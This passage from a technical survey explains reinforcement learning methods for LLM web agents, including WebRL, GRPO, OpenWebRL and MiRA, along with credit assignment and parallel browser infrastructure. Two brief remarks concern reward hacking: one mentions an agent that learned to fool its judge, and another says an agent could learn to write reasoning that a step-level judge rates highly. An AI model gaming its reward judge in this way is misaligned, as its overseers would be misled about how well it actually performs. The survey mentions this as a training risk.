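where $\nu$ is the collection of recorded steps and $A$ is an estimate of $A^*$. The equation holds for every action in every state, whichever policy happened to choose it, so in principle $\nu$ can include attempts by old versions of the agent. In practice Qi and colleagues limit it to attempts by the current policy and earlier successes.

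The gradient shows what the update does to a single action:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -2\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \nu}\left[\left(A(s,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

The last factor is the one from behaviour cloning, which makes the recorded action more likely. The factor in front of it sets the strength and direction of the change. At the start of a phase, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so this factor equals the advantage. In the example with $\beta = 1$, it starts at 0.45, drops to about 0.23 when the probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.25, and reaches zero when the probability is 0.31. Above that probability, the factor is negative and the update lowers the probability again. An action with a negative advantage becomes less likely in the same way, until it reaches its own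 target probability.

Fitting the policy to the same target $\pi^*$ by minimising the KL divergence, instead of the squared difference in logarithms, gives advantage-weighted regression, which is cloning with exponential weights. Qi and colleagues object that this method assumes that its data come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and can't make bad actions less likely. For example, if the agent rarely samples a click on the right button, training raises the probability of the wrong actions, which makes the right one even harder to find.

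The squared loss performed better in their experiment, but some of the difference could come from extra data. The squared-loss version also trained on the replay buffer, while the other version used only data sampled from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

### What the critic learns

The critic starts as a copy of the model trained by behaviour cloning, with a new output layer that gives a single number between 0 and 1. Its loss is the cross-entropy between that number and the outcome of the attempt:

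$$\mathcal{L}(V) = -\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) \log V(s_t) + (1 - R(\tau)) \log (1 - V(s_t))\right].$$

If the agent reaches the same page in ten attempts at a task and three of them succeed, the critic minimizes its loss by assigning that page a value of 0.3. Value functions traditionally use squared error, but Bai and colleagues had found that cross-entropy improved DigiRL by about 12%.

So the critic estimates the probability of success, whereas the derivation calls for $V^*$, which subtracts the penalties for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and assumes that the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Qi and colleagues prove that a critic trained on past data still leads to a better policy, but the value functions in their proof include the penalty terms, which a critic trained only on outcomes doesn't learn. The mismatch is small when $\beta$ is small, but for larger values the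 case for the method depends more on its experimental results than on the theory.

The approximation makes some targets impossible to reach. With the exact $A^*$, the target probabilities always add up to 1. With the estimate, an action with a probability of 0.8 and an advantage of 0.45 gets a target of 1.25 when $\beta = 1$. The model can only push the probability towards 1, so the loss never reaches zero.

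The replay buffer also skews the critic, because it contains only successes and WebRL trains the critic on them along with the new attempts. If 30 of 100 new attempts succeed and the system adds 100 stored successes, the share of successes in the critic's data rises from 30% to 65%. This should make the critic's estimates too high for pages that appear in stored attempts. But the agent did better when the critic trained on both sources than on new attempts alone, so the extra data seems to have helped more than the bias hurt.

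### Dividing credit among the steps

WebRL's advantage estimate is an average of two quantities:

$$A(s_t,a_t) = \lambda\left[r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right] + (1-\lambda)\left[R(\tau) - V(s_t)\right], \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

The first bracket is the critic's estimate of what this one action changed, so it is only as accurate as the critic. The second bracket compares the final outcome with the critic's prediction from before the action. The outcome is observed rather than estimated, but it also depends on everything the agent did afterwards.

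Suppose the critic values the shop's dashboard at 0.3, and the agent then opens the right report, which the critic values at 0.5. If the attempt succeeds, the click's advantage is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.45$. If it fails, perhaps because the agent later mistypes a date, the advantage is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times (-0.3) = -0.05$. The update therefore makes the click much more likely after a success and only slightly less likely after a failure. With the second bracket alone, at full weight, the click's advantage after the failure would have been −0.3.

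The same formula gives less satisfying results for other steps:

| Step | Value before and after | Advantage if the attempt succeeds | Advantage if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful click | 0.3, then 0.5 | +0.45 | −0.05 |
| Pointless scroll | 0.3, then 0.3 | +0.35 | −0.15 |
| Wrong turn | 0.3, then 0.1 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Correct step near the end | 0.8, then 0.85 | +0.13 | −0.38 |

A wrong turn in an attempt that eventually succeeds still becomes more likely, and a correct step late in a failed attempt becomes much less likely. These errors cancel over many attempts if the critic is accurate. After the wrong turn, the agent succeeds 10% of the time, so the average advantage is $0.1 \times 0.25 + 0.9 \times (-0.25) = -0.2$, exactly the drop in value. The method therefore depends on having both successes and failures from similar pages, in realistic proportions.

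In their experiments, Qi and colleagues also applied a discount of 0.9 per step, so that quick successes count for more than slow ones. The discount multiplies $V(s_{t+1})$ by 0.9 and the final reward by 0.9 for each remaining step. A success five steps away is then worth 0.59, and the useful click's advantage falls from 0.45 to 0.22. But the critic still estimates the undiscounted chance of success, so the update can slightly discourage an action that worked. If the critic estimates a 0.9 chance of success both before and after a sensible step, and the attempt succeeds five steps later, the formula gives that step an advantage of −0.2.

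### The replay buffer

After each phase, WebRL adds the successful attempts to its buffer. In the next phase, the latest version of the agent measures how surprising it finds each stored action, using perplexity. For an action of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, this is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\right),$$

or 1 divided by the (geometric) average probability per token. The system reuses only actions with a perplexity between 1/0.95 and 1/0.5, which means that the agent gives their tokens an average probability between 0.5 and 0.95. Actions above that range are already habits. Those below it are so unlike what the agent would now do that learning them could disrupt the rest of its behaviour. The amount of replayed data can be at most twice the amount of new data.

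Qi and colleagues tested the filter over a single phase of training:

| Stored actions used | Success rate after one phase |
|---|---|
| All | 29.1% |
| Very familiar (average probability above 0.95) | 27.9% |
| Moderately familiar (0.5 to 0.95) | 31.5% |
| Unfamiliar (below 0.5) | 23.0% |

Replaying only unfamiliar actions was clearly worse than using the chosen range, and the agent completed 14 fewer of the 165 test tasks. With the chosen range, it completed four more tasks than with no filter, a difference that could be chance.

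Adding failed attempts to the buffer made progress slower and more erratic. The researchers attribute this to correct actions in those attempts getting negative advantages because the attempt failed later. The table of advantages supports this for late steps. A second reason is probably that old failures go out of date. An agent that has stopped mistyping dates would succeed from many pages where its older version failed, and replaying those failures trains it to avoid pages that are now useful. An old success may also contain wrong turns, but it shows a route that works.

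### What happens when parts are removed

Qi and colleagues trained versions of WebRL with one or two components removed. Each training run started from the same cloned Llama-3.1-8B and lasted eight phases.

| Version | Success on WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|
| Full WebRL | 42.4% |
| Without the KL penalty | 33–35% |
| Without the curriculum of new tasks | 33–35% |
| Without the replay buffer | 24.8% |
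| Without the replay buffer or the KL penalty | 20.0% |
| Starting model | 20.6% |

The replay buffer mattered most. Without it, the agent got worse over time, and after eight phases of training it solved only seven more tasks than the starting model. With the penalty removed too, it lost all its gains. The version without the penalty used REINFORCE, a basic method that multiplies each action's cloning gradient by its advantage and doesn't limit how far the policy moves.

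The buffer and the penalty have partly overlapping effects. In single-phase tests without the buffer, a $\beta$ of 1 or more constrained the policy so strongly that it learned little. With the buffer, success stayed high at larger values of $\beta$. A $\beta$ of 0.01 gave poor results with or without the buffer, because the agent overfitted to the latest data.

WebRL's 12-point lead over DigiRL combines the effects of its tasks and its update rule, and the curriculum result helps to separate them. On a fixed set of tasks, WebRL scored only two to four points above DigiRL's 30.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Giving DigiRL the curriculum improved it considerably, though it stayed below full WebRL. Most of the lead therefore seems to come from the new tasks, and the evidence that WebRL's update rule is better than DigiRL's is fairly weak. The evidence that it is better than plain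 advantage-weighted regression, which scored 28.5%, is weaker still, because that baseline trained only on attempts from WebRL's first phase.

Qi and colleagues ran the full system with four random seeds, and its final score beat every baseline each time. The scores varied more than those of the baselines on fixed tasks because each run generates different instructions.

None of these versions removes the critic, so they don't show whether it helps enough to justify the extra computing resources. The critic is about as large as the policy, and during a phase the system also needs the previous policy for the penalty and the 8B reward model that marks the attempts. DigiRL's ten-point lead over filtered cloning is evidence that value functions help on phones. But for WebGym, Bai and colleagues trained an agent without a critic and still gained nearly 17 points on their test, with far more tasks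 than WebRL had. They used a version of REINFORCE that they note is equivalent to filtered behaviour cloning on fresh attempts, or to reward-weighted regression with a cut-off.

### Does this count as online learning?

WebRL's full title includes the word "online", but other researchers describe the system differently. Wei and colleagues accept that it learns by trial and error, but class it as off-policy and group it with "offline or iterative off-policy" methods. They argue that such methods interrupt the agent's interaction with the website and add work, such as maintaining a buffer and filtering out old attempts. In *DynaWeb*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite WebRL in the introduction as an example of online reinforcement learning, but list it in their experiments as the "offline reinforcement learning" baseline.

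A method is online if the agent makes new attempts during training and off-policy if it also reuses older ones, so it can be both. Much of the disagreement comes from treating whether a method is online and whether it is off-policy as the same question.

| Method | New attempts during training | Older attempts reused |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage-weighted regression, as tested by Qi and colleagues | No | Yes |
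| DigiRL | Yes | Yes |
| WebRL | Yes, in phases | Yes, successes only |
| WebAgent-R1 | Yes | No |

WebRL is online and off-policy, and Qi and colleagues themselves call the algorithm off-policy. A single phase could be called offline, because training starts only after the agent has collected attempts and the reward model has marked them. Ding and colleagues describe their baseline in roughly these terms. The whole process is online, because the updated agent goes back to the websites at the start of every phase. Whether a method counts as offline can also depend on how researchers run it. In its original form, advantage-weighted regression collects new attempts in every round, but Wei and colleagues mark it as having no trial and error, which is accurate only for the way Qi and colleagues used it.

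"Online" also doesn't have to mean connected to the internet. Ding and colleagues call their training online, although their agent practises on pages that a language model predicts, and they replace half of its simulated attempts with recordings of expert attempts.

Fresh attempts seem to help. DigiRL scored 45.8% on the shopping tasks when it trained on about 1,500 attempts collected in advance by the starting model. It scored 67.2% when it began with about 500 of those and made another 1,000 itself as it learned. Websites also change. When Bai and colleagues trained an agent on attempts from 1 to 3 June and tested it from 7 to 11 June, its success rate gradually fell, while the success rate of a copy that kept training held steady.

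The value of reusing old attempts is harder to judge. WebRL made little progress without them, yet WebAgent-R1, which has no buffer, scored slightly higher on the same benchmark than WebRL did with one. The tasks may explain the difference. WebRL replaces its instructions in every phase, so it needs old attempts to retain what it learned from earlier ones, whereas WebAgent-R1 trains on the same 647 tasks throughout.

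## Updating the model by comparing attempts at the same task

A critic is about as large as the model being trained, and its estimates can be wrong. WebAgent-R1, the system Wei and colleagues built, does not use one. Instead, the model attempts the same task several times, and the group's average result replaces the critic's estimate. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published this method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in 2024 as a way to train models on mathematics problems. Wei and colleagues adapted it to attempts with several steps, because a browser task needs many responses rather than the one needed for a mathematics problem.

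### How a group of attempts becomes a signal

For each task, the training system does the following:

1. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts. It chooses its words with some randomness, so the attempts differ.
2. The checker gives attempt $i$ a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0.
3. The system compares each reward with the others in the group, which gives the attempt's advantage $A_i$.
4. Every token that the model wrote during attempt $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

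The advantage in step 3 is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Suppose the model attempts the best-sellers task eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each failure gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. Other results give other advantages:

| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
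|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success or failure has a large effect on the update. But if all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

The exact numbers depend on the convention for computing the variance. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$, which changes +1.73 and −0.58 to +1.62 and −0.54.

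### The loss in WebAgent-R1

Wei and colleagues train the model by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{G}\,\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}\,\sum_{k=1}^{n_{ij}} \frac{C_{ijk} - \beta D_{\text{KL}}}{G\, m_i\, n_{ij}},$$

where

$$C_{ijk} = \min\left\{\rho_{ijk}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{ijk},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)A_i\right\}, \qquad \rho_{ijk} = \frac{\pi_\theta(x_{ijk} \mid q, x_{ij,<k})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_{ijk} \mid q, x_{ij,<k})}.$$

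- $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and $m_i$ is the number of actions in attempt $i$.
- $n_{ij}$ is the length in tokens of the $j$-th action of that attempt. $x_{ijk}$ is the action's $k$-th token, and $x_{ij,<k}$ stands for the tokens before that one.
- $q$ is the task. The formula leaves out the page and the earlier actions, which the model also sees.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model during the update, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version that made the attempts.
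- $\rho_{ijk}$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and $C_{ijk}$ is the attempt's advantage multiplied by this ratio, within the limits set by the clip.
- $\text{clip}$ replaces a ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$ and one above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is 0.2.
- $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a KL penalty like WebRL's, and $\beta$ is its weight. At 0.001, the penalty is tiny next to advantages of around 1.

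As in behaviour cloning, the loss covers only tokens the model generated. The harness keeps shortening the history, so the system must identify these tokens again at every step.

The clip stops one batch of attempts from changing the model too much. If a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model made a successful attempt, the loss stops raising that probability once it reaches 0.12. For a failed attempt, the loss stops lowering it at 0.08. Because the formula takes a minimum, the clip only blocks further movement in the intended direction. If an update accidentally raises the token's probability to 0.15 after a failed attempt, the loss can still lower it. The clip has no effect on the first update after a round of attempts, because the old and new models are still identical and every ratio is 1.

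Qwen2.5-3B's results are the clearest evidence for the method. The model completed 33 WebArena-Lite tasks (20.0%) after behaviour cloning and 56 (33.9%) after GRPO.

The better-known score of 44.8% with Llama-3.1-8B is harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues started that run from a checkpoint that the WebRL team had released, to make the comparison fair, because WebRL had trained on extra tasks written by GPT-4. This makes sense only if the checkpoint had already been through WebRL's training. If it had, GRPO added 2.4 points to WebRL's published score of 42.4%, or 6 points to the 38.8% that Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) report for the released checkpoint in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The 44.8% would then be poor evidence that GRPO can replace WebRL's generated tasks, critic and replay buffer, because the model would already have benefited from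 all three.

### When every attempt fails

Before behaviour cloning, Qwen2.5-3B completed 6.1% of the WebArena-Lite tasks. If it had that chance of success on every training task, all eight attempts in a group would fail with probability $(1 - 0.061)^8$, or about 60%. At the 20% it reached after cloning, the probability would be $0.8^8$, or about 17%. Cloning would therefore roughly double the share of groups that provide any learning signal, from about 40% to 83%.

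For any given average success rate, the fewest groups fail entirely when all tasks are equally difficult. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so more groups fail. Suppose the 6.1% average comes from a model that solves a tenth of the tasks 61% of the time and never solves the rest. Then about 90% of groups fail entirely, and the model practises only on tasks it can already solve.

A larger group is more likely to include a success. If each attempt has a 6.1% chance of success, a group of 32 would fail entirely only 13% of the time, but it needs four times as many browser attempts as a group of eight. The lack of signal when every attempt fails is probably one reason why Qwen2.5-3B got slightly worse when Wei and colleagues skipped the cloning stage.

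### What OpenWebRL changed

Yang and colleagues trained OpenWebRL with groups of five attempts and a modified loss. WebAgent-R1's loss divides each attempt's contribution by the number of actions in it. If a successful attempt has an advantage of +1.73, each action gets a weight of 0.35 when the attempt takes 5 steps, but only 0.07 when it takes 25. Yang and colleagues removed this division because it weakens the signal from harder tasks, which need more steps. Every action therefore gets the full advantage. They still average over the tokens within each response, so a long response doesn't count for more than a short one.

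Long failures also count for more under this rule, because a failed attempt of 15 steps now makes 15 responses less likely, each at full strength. This may have encouraged the agent to finish sooner. Its attempts on Online-Mind2Web fell from an average of 14.0 steps to 8.9 over 80 rounds of training. But the agent was also getting better at the tasks, and the first stage of training had a 15-step limit, so the rule may have contributed little to the drop.

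The lower clipping limit still uses $\epsilon = 0.2$, but the upper limit now uses 0.28, so a token with a probability of 0.10 can rise to 0.128 before clipping zeroes its gradient. The higher limit matters mostly for unlikely tokens, since a token at 0.9 can't rise by even 20%. Yang and colleagues don't explain this choice. The usual argument is that a low upper limit keeps rare but useful actions rare, so the model settles too early into a few behaviors.

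OpenWebRL drops the KL penalty and a common bonus for randomness so that only the reward drives training. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory that a reference copy of the model would take up. This looks risky, because WebRL lost seven to nine points without its KL penalty. OpenWebRL may need the penalty less because it collects new attempts after every short round of updates, while WebRL trained in long phases on changing tasks.

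The last change is dynamic sampling, which Yang and colleagues took from DAPO, an earlier system for training language models. OpenWebRL discards every group whose attempts all received the same reward, and it keeps collecting until it has 48 usable groups, or 240 attempts. With no KL penalty, the discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the update, so replacing them gives every update the same number of informative groups.

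Dynamic sampling also works as a curriculum, because it concentrates training on tasks that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. A group of five attempts has mixed results 23% of the time if the agent's chance of success is 5%, 67% of the time at 20%, 94% at 50% and 41% at 90%. WebRL's critic filters tasks for the same purpose, but it relies on a prediction from the first page, whereas dynamic sampling uses real attempts. The drawback is that many of those attempts are wasted. OpenWebRL's 140 rounds could use at most 33,600 attempts, and the team collected about 54,000, so more than a third never contributed to an update.

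The reward of −1 for repeated formatting errors can make ordinary failures more likely. Suppose one attempt in a group of five gets −1 for these errors, and the other four fail in the ordinary way and get 0. The group stays in the batch because its rewards are unequal. The attempt with formatting errors gets an advantage of −2.0 and the other four get +0.5 each, so the update reinforces the ordinary failures. After a warm start, repeated formatting errors are probably too rare for this to do much harm.

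### How much to reuse each batch

Yang and colleagues ran one version without dynamic sampling, using a fixed number of groups per round whether or not they were informative. Training reward and success on test tasks both fluctuated more, and the agent improved more slowly. These results are training curves rather than final benchmark scores, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

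Another ablation varied the number of update epochs, or passes over the same batch of attempts. Browser attempts are slow to collect, so using each one several times saves time. But after the first updates, the attempts come from a slightly older version of the model, so the training is no longer strictly on-policy. Two passes per batch worked best. With one, the agent learned slowly and did worse on the test tasks. With three, success on the test tasks peaked early and then declined. Training reward stayed high and so did not show the decline, as with the agent that learned to fool its judge.

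### Cloning only the successes

For WebGym, Bai and colleagues trained the agent to imitate its own new successes and ignored its failures. They expected learning from failures to improve results further, but left it out because training is more stable without negative updates and they wanted to experiment quickly.

If the agent succeeds in seven of eight attempts at an easy task and one of eight at a hard task, cloning reinforces seven attempts at the easy task and only one at the hard task. Tasks the agent already does well therefore dominate the update. Under GRPO, the positive advantages add up to 2.65 for each task. GRPO also gives the one failed attempt at the easy task a strong negative signal, whereas cloning gives it none.

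In OpenWebRL, Yang and colleagues compared GRPO with further cloning on successful attempts only, starting from the same warm-started model. Cloning's training reward looked competitive at first, but its success on the test tasks fell steadily and ended below 30%, while GRPO's rose to more than 50%. Both figures exclude tasks that a blocked page or a lost browser session cut short. The cloning version also lacked dynamic sampling, so not all of the gap comes from the treatment of failed attempts, which cloning discards.

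This result is hard to reconcile with WebGym's gain of nearly 17 points from the same kind of cloning. The number of tasks may explain part of the difference, since WebGym had over a hundred times as many as OpenWebRL, whose agent would have repeatedly cloned its own successes on the same tasks. WebGym also reports the best point on each curve, so its scores would not show any later decline. A reasonable reading is that cloning successes can work for a while with plenty of varied tasks, and that GRPO is safer for long training on a small set.

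### Keeping the critic

GRPO takes its clipped update from an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO uses a critic to compute advantages, so steps in the same attempt can receive different advantages. GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same advantage, which saves the compute and memory needed to train and store a critic.

ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 (2025), an agent that operates computers from screenshots, is the main example of PPO in this area. Yang and colleagues list it as trained with multi-turn PPO in a computer-use sandbox, with rewards from several kinds of judge. ByteDance did not release the weights, data or code, so outsiders can't rerun the training with GRPO to measure what the critic contributed. OpenWebRL's ablations don't include PPO either. Wang and colleagues report that WebRL's squared loss worked better than PPO-style updates for their web agent, which they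 attribute to greater numerical stability and better use of old attempts. This result favours a different loss but doesn't establish whether a critic is worth having.

### One reward for every step

GRPO's biggest weakness on long tasks is that it gives every step in an attempt the same advantage. In the best-sellers task, an agent might open the right report, choose the right period and then mistype the end date. If two of the eight attempts in the group succeed, the correct clicks and the typing error all get an advantage of −0.58. An agent that opens three irrelevant menus before finding the report and answering correctly gets +1.73 for every step, including opening those menus. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

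Comparing attempts solves part of it. Suppose four of the eight attempts open the Bestsellers report, including both successes, and the other four open the wrong report. The right click gets +1.73 twice and −0.58 twice, for a total of +2.31. The wrong click gets −0.58 four times, for a total of −2.31. The update therefore favours the right click even though the system never examined it separately. (These totals ignore the division by length.)

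The comparison is noisy, though. A pointless scroll that occurs in both successes and in no other attempt gets +3.46, more than the click that mattered. Such coincidences average out over many groups, but they are more likely in a 30-step attempt than in a five-step one, and browser attempts are too slow to run millions of them.

WebGym includes a simple partial fix that removes a step from the training data if the screenshot stays the same after the action, even when the attempt succeeded. Ordinary training had already made the agent repeat useless actions less often, and with the filter it learned from substantially fewer attempts. The filter only catches actions that change nothing on the screen, so a click that opens the wrong page still gets full credit.

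### Rewards for reaching milestones

Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind give partial credit for progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro splits each task into subgoals, such as clicking the "Clone" button and choosing the SSH option when copying a repository on GitLab. After a successful attempt, a checker identifies when the agent reached each subgoal.

The system converts this into a progress score between 0 and 1. Suppose a nine-step success reaches the first of three subgoals at step 2 and the second at step 4. Progress is 0.33 at step 2 and 0.67 at step 4, and then rises evenly to 1 at step 9, which puts step 7 at 0.87. A model called the potential critic, $P$, learns to predict this score from the current page and the past actions. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each step becomes

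$$r'_t = r_t + \alpha\left[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward, $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $\alpha$ sets how much progress counts. A step that brings the agent closer to the goal earns something immediately, and a step that takes it further away costs something. Because the bonus depends on the change in progress, it cancels out if the agent goes in a circle. The agent can't earn more by reaching the same milestone repeatedly.

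Subgoals are a useful but imperfect guide to whether an attempt succeeds. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded. But only 60% of successful attempts completed every subgoal, since the others took a different route. Requiring every subgoal would therefore have penalized many successful attempts, and Wang and colleagues use subgoals only to supplement the final reward.

The MiRA training method builds on WebRL's loss, critic and replay buffer, so it provides a test of step-level rewards outside GRPO. Starting from the same cloned version of Google's open Gemma 3 12B, the agent reached 43.0% on WebArena-Lite with MiRA, 35.1% with WebRL and 33.3% with DigiRL.

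| Website | WebRL | MiRA |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| GitLab | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| Shop administration | 40.0% | 54.3% |
| Map | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| Shop | 20.0% | 28.9% |

MiRA's overall lead over WebRL is about 13 tasks, which is encouraging but could be partly due to chance. MiRA also had extra information, because its potential critic had already been trained on attempts at 1,237 tasks, some of them by the Llama model trained with WebRL. Unlike WebAgent-R1, MiRA relies on a proprietary model to write and check the subgoals.

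### Judging single actions

In *WebArbiter*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge actions directly. It reads the task, the history, the current page and two possible next actions with the agent's reasoning for each. It then writes principles for the situation, such as whether an action makes progress, and applies them to both actions to choose the better one.

The 7B version started from Qwen2.5-7B and was trained on about 30,000 pairs of actions from Mind2Web, each with one action from an expert's demonstration and one from a rejected attempt. On 10,000 pairs, it was trained to imitate explanations written by OpenAI's o3. On the rest, it was trained with GRPO, with a reward of +1 for choosing the expert's action and −1 for choosing the other. In a test with one correct action and four wrong ones, it ranked the correct action first in 74.6% of cases, compared with 65.5%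 for GPT-5. On the WebArena part of the test, GPT-5 scored slightly higher, 71.6% to 68.7%.

Zhang and colleagues then used the model to guide agents on WebArena-Lite. At every step the agent proposed five actions, and the judge picked one through a knockout tournament.

| Who picks the action | Agent built on GPT-4o-mini | Agent built on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 23.5% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.5% | 33.0% |
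| WebShepherd-8B, an earlier step-level judge | 34.3% | 40.7% |
| WebArbiter-7B | 40.5% | 47.0% |

Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge barely helped, so the gain came from better choices and not just from having five options. This is good evidence that a small model can recognise useful steps on web pages, but not evidence about training, because the agents' weights never changed. Zhang and colleagues say that using the judge as a training reward is an open question.

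The judge compares actions on the same page, but the attempts in a GRPO group soon reach different pages, so the system would probably have to generate alternative actions at every step for the judge to compare. An agent could also learn to write the kind of reasoning that the judge rates highly, and a step-level judge would give it many more chances to do this than a judge that scores only the finished attempt.

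### Remedies tested on other kinds of task

Several newer methods fit more directly into GRPO, but their results come from tasks other than realistic web navigation. In ProCAP, Zhong and colleagues keep the group advantage and add a separate credit for each step. A judge labels whether the step made progress, used known information properly and respected the task's limits, and fixed rules turn these labels into a number. In one example, an agent has to remove a song from every playlist. It deletes the song from one playlist but overlooks another it has already seen. The step gets +0.5 for the progress and −0.6 for the oversight, for a total of −0.1 before any further limits apply. Because steps can get different credit even when every attempt in the group fails, the agent can still learn from those attempts.

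ProCAP beat plain GRPO by an average of 4.1 points with a 4B model and 9.9 points with a 9B model across three benchmarks. One is AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps by writing code. None of the three tests browser navigation like WebArena's.

Two other methods are for agents that search for information. *ABSeeker* (2026) works backwards from the correct answer to the clues that lead to it, then scores each step by those clues. *STAMP* (2026) checks which cited documents support the agent's answer and credits the actions that first found them. Both need an answer supported by evidence, so they would be of little use for a task like changing a delivery address.

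GiGPO finds points where several attempts at a task reach the same page or situation, and compares what happened next in each attempt. This gives a step-level advantage without a critic or an extra judge. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refines this method with GACA, which relies more on these local comparisons when the model gave its own response a low probability. With a 1.5B model, published success rates on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, are 72.8% for GRPO, 86.7% for GiGPO and 96.9% for GACA. On WebShop, a simplified online shop, they are 56.8%, 67.4% and 81.0%. The GRPO and GiGPO scores come from an earlier paper with its own training setup, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

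These simulated environments suit the method because attempts often pass through identical situations. Self-hosted copies of websites might suit it too, since they return to the same state before each attempt. On live sites, exact matches are rare because prices, adverts and recommendations change. Even when two attempts reach identical pages, their earlier actions can differ in ways the pages don't show, such as when only one agent has set a filter.

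## Running the browsers and keeping the history short

Each of these update rules needs a steady supply of browser attempts, and collecting them usually takes far longer than the updates. OpenWebRL used about 54,000 attempts. If each took two minutes, a single browser would need 75 days to collect them, so training systems run dozens or hundreds of browsers at once.

### Collecting attempts in parallel

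The simplest way to run the browsers is in lockstep. The system captures all the pages, sends them to the model together, and waits until every browser has carried out its action. Suppose a page normally loads in 2 seconds, but one load in 100 takes 20. With 256 browsers, 92% of steps include at least one slow page and take 20 seconds. The GPUs that run the model are idle during the wait, and the browsers are idle while the model responds.

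In the system that Bai and colleagues built for WebGym, each browser runs without waiting for the others. Machines without GPUs run the browsers, and GPU machines run the model. A browser sends its screenshot as soon as the page is ready, and a new attempt starts as soon as an old one ends. The team timed the collection of 1,800 attempts, averaging 13.2 steps each, with 24 H100 GPUs. On 64 CPUs, the lockstep method took 264 minutes and the asynchronous one took 48.6. With 128 CPUs, the asynchronous time fell to about 30 minutes, and adding more CPUs made little difference because the GPUs had become the bottleneck. At that speed, 54,000 attempts would take 15 hours, compared with five and a half days in lockstep on 64 CPUs.

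The order in which the browser machines handle requests also affects how long the model waits for input. If 180 attempts start together and all requests join one queue, the first 60 pages may open within a second, but the requests to capture them wait behind the other 120 page loads, and the model has no input in the meantime. Bai and colleagues gave each type of request its own queue, so the first screenshots reach the model sooner. This also greatly reduced crashes when 256 browsers shared 64 CPUs.

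Only the collection is asynchronous. The model's weights stay the same until a batch of attempts is complete, so the data remain on-policy. Wei and colleagues collect their groups similarly, in separate browsers that open the same starting page and keep their own cookies.

### Self-hosted websites

Agents with separate cookies can still be using the same copy of a website. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *WEBSERV* that the agents in WebAgent-R1 share a server, so one agent's changes can affect another's attempt. Suppose eight agents are told to cancel a customer's latest order. The first to finish cancels it, and the others find it already cancelled or cancel the wrong one. GRPO assumes that all eight attempts began in the same situation, so it would treat the other seven as bad attempts, although those agents may only have been slower.

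The remedy is to give every attempt its own copy of the website, which is expensive with Docker, the tool that WebArena uses to package and run its sites. When an agent changes one database entry, Docker copies the whole file that contains it, and that file can take up several gigabytes. WEBSERV uses a different tool, Incus, which copies only the small blocks of the disk that change. Lu and colleagues measured the difference on WebArena's shop:

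| Per copy of the shop | Docker | WEBSERV |
|---|---|---|
| Launch time | 9.0 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Storage | 6.78 GiB | 28 MiB |
| Memory | 1.63 GiB | 1.74 GiB |

Two hundred copies of the shop would need about 1.3 TiB of storage with Docker and less than 6 GiB with WEBSERV. Lu and colleagues report running more than 200 on one machine and expect the design to scale to thousands, but that machine's 1,024 GiB of memory would hold fewer than 600.

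WEBSERV also guards against showing the model outdated pages. After each action, many harnesses wait for a fixed time or a full page reload, but modern sites often update only part of a page. The model may then see the page before its click has taken effect, and click again. WEBSERV tracks the page's network requests and passes the page to the model only after a quiet period, such as half a second. If the page never settles, the harness returns an error.

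Lu and colleagues trained two models with up to 512 attempts running in parallel, so the system works at scale. However, they did not train the same model on a shared server, so it is unclear how much interference harms learning. Interference can't prevent learning entirely, because WebAgent-R1's 3B model gained 14 points on a shared server. In WEBSERV, reinforcement learning added only 3 to 4 points to the gains from imitation.

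### Live websites

Researchers can't reset a live website or give each agent its own copy, and the site's content can change between visits. Pop-ups, redirects and dropped connections can also ruin a good attempt. If four attempts in a group of five succeed and the fifth fails because the browser crashed, the fifth gets an advantage of −2.0, and the update discourages every action the agent took in that attempt.

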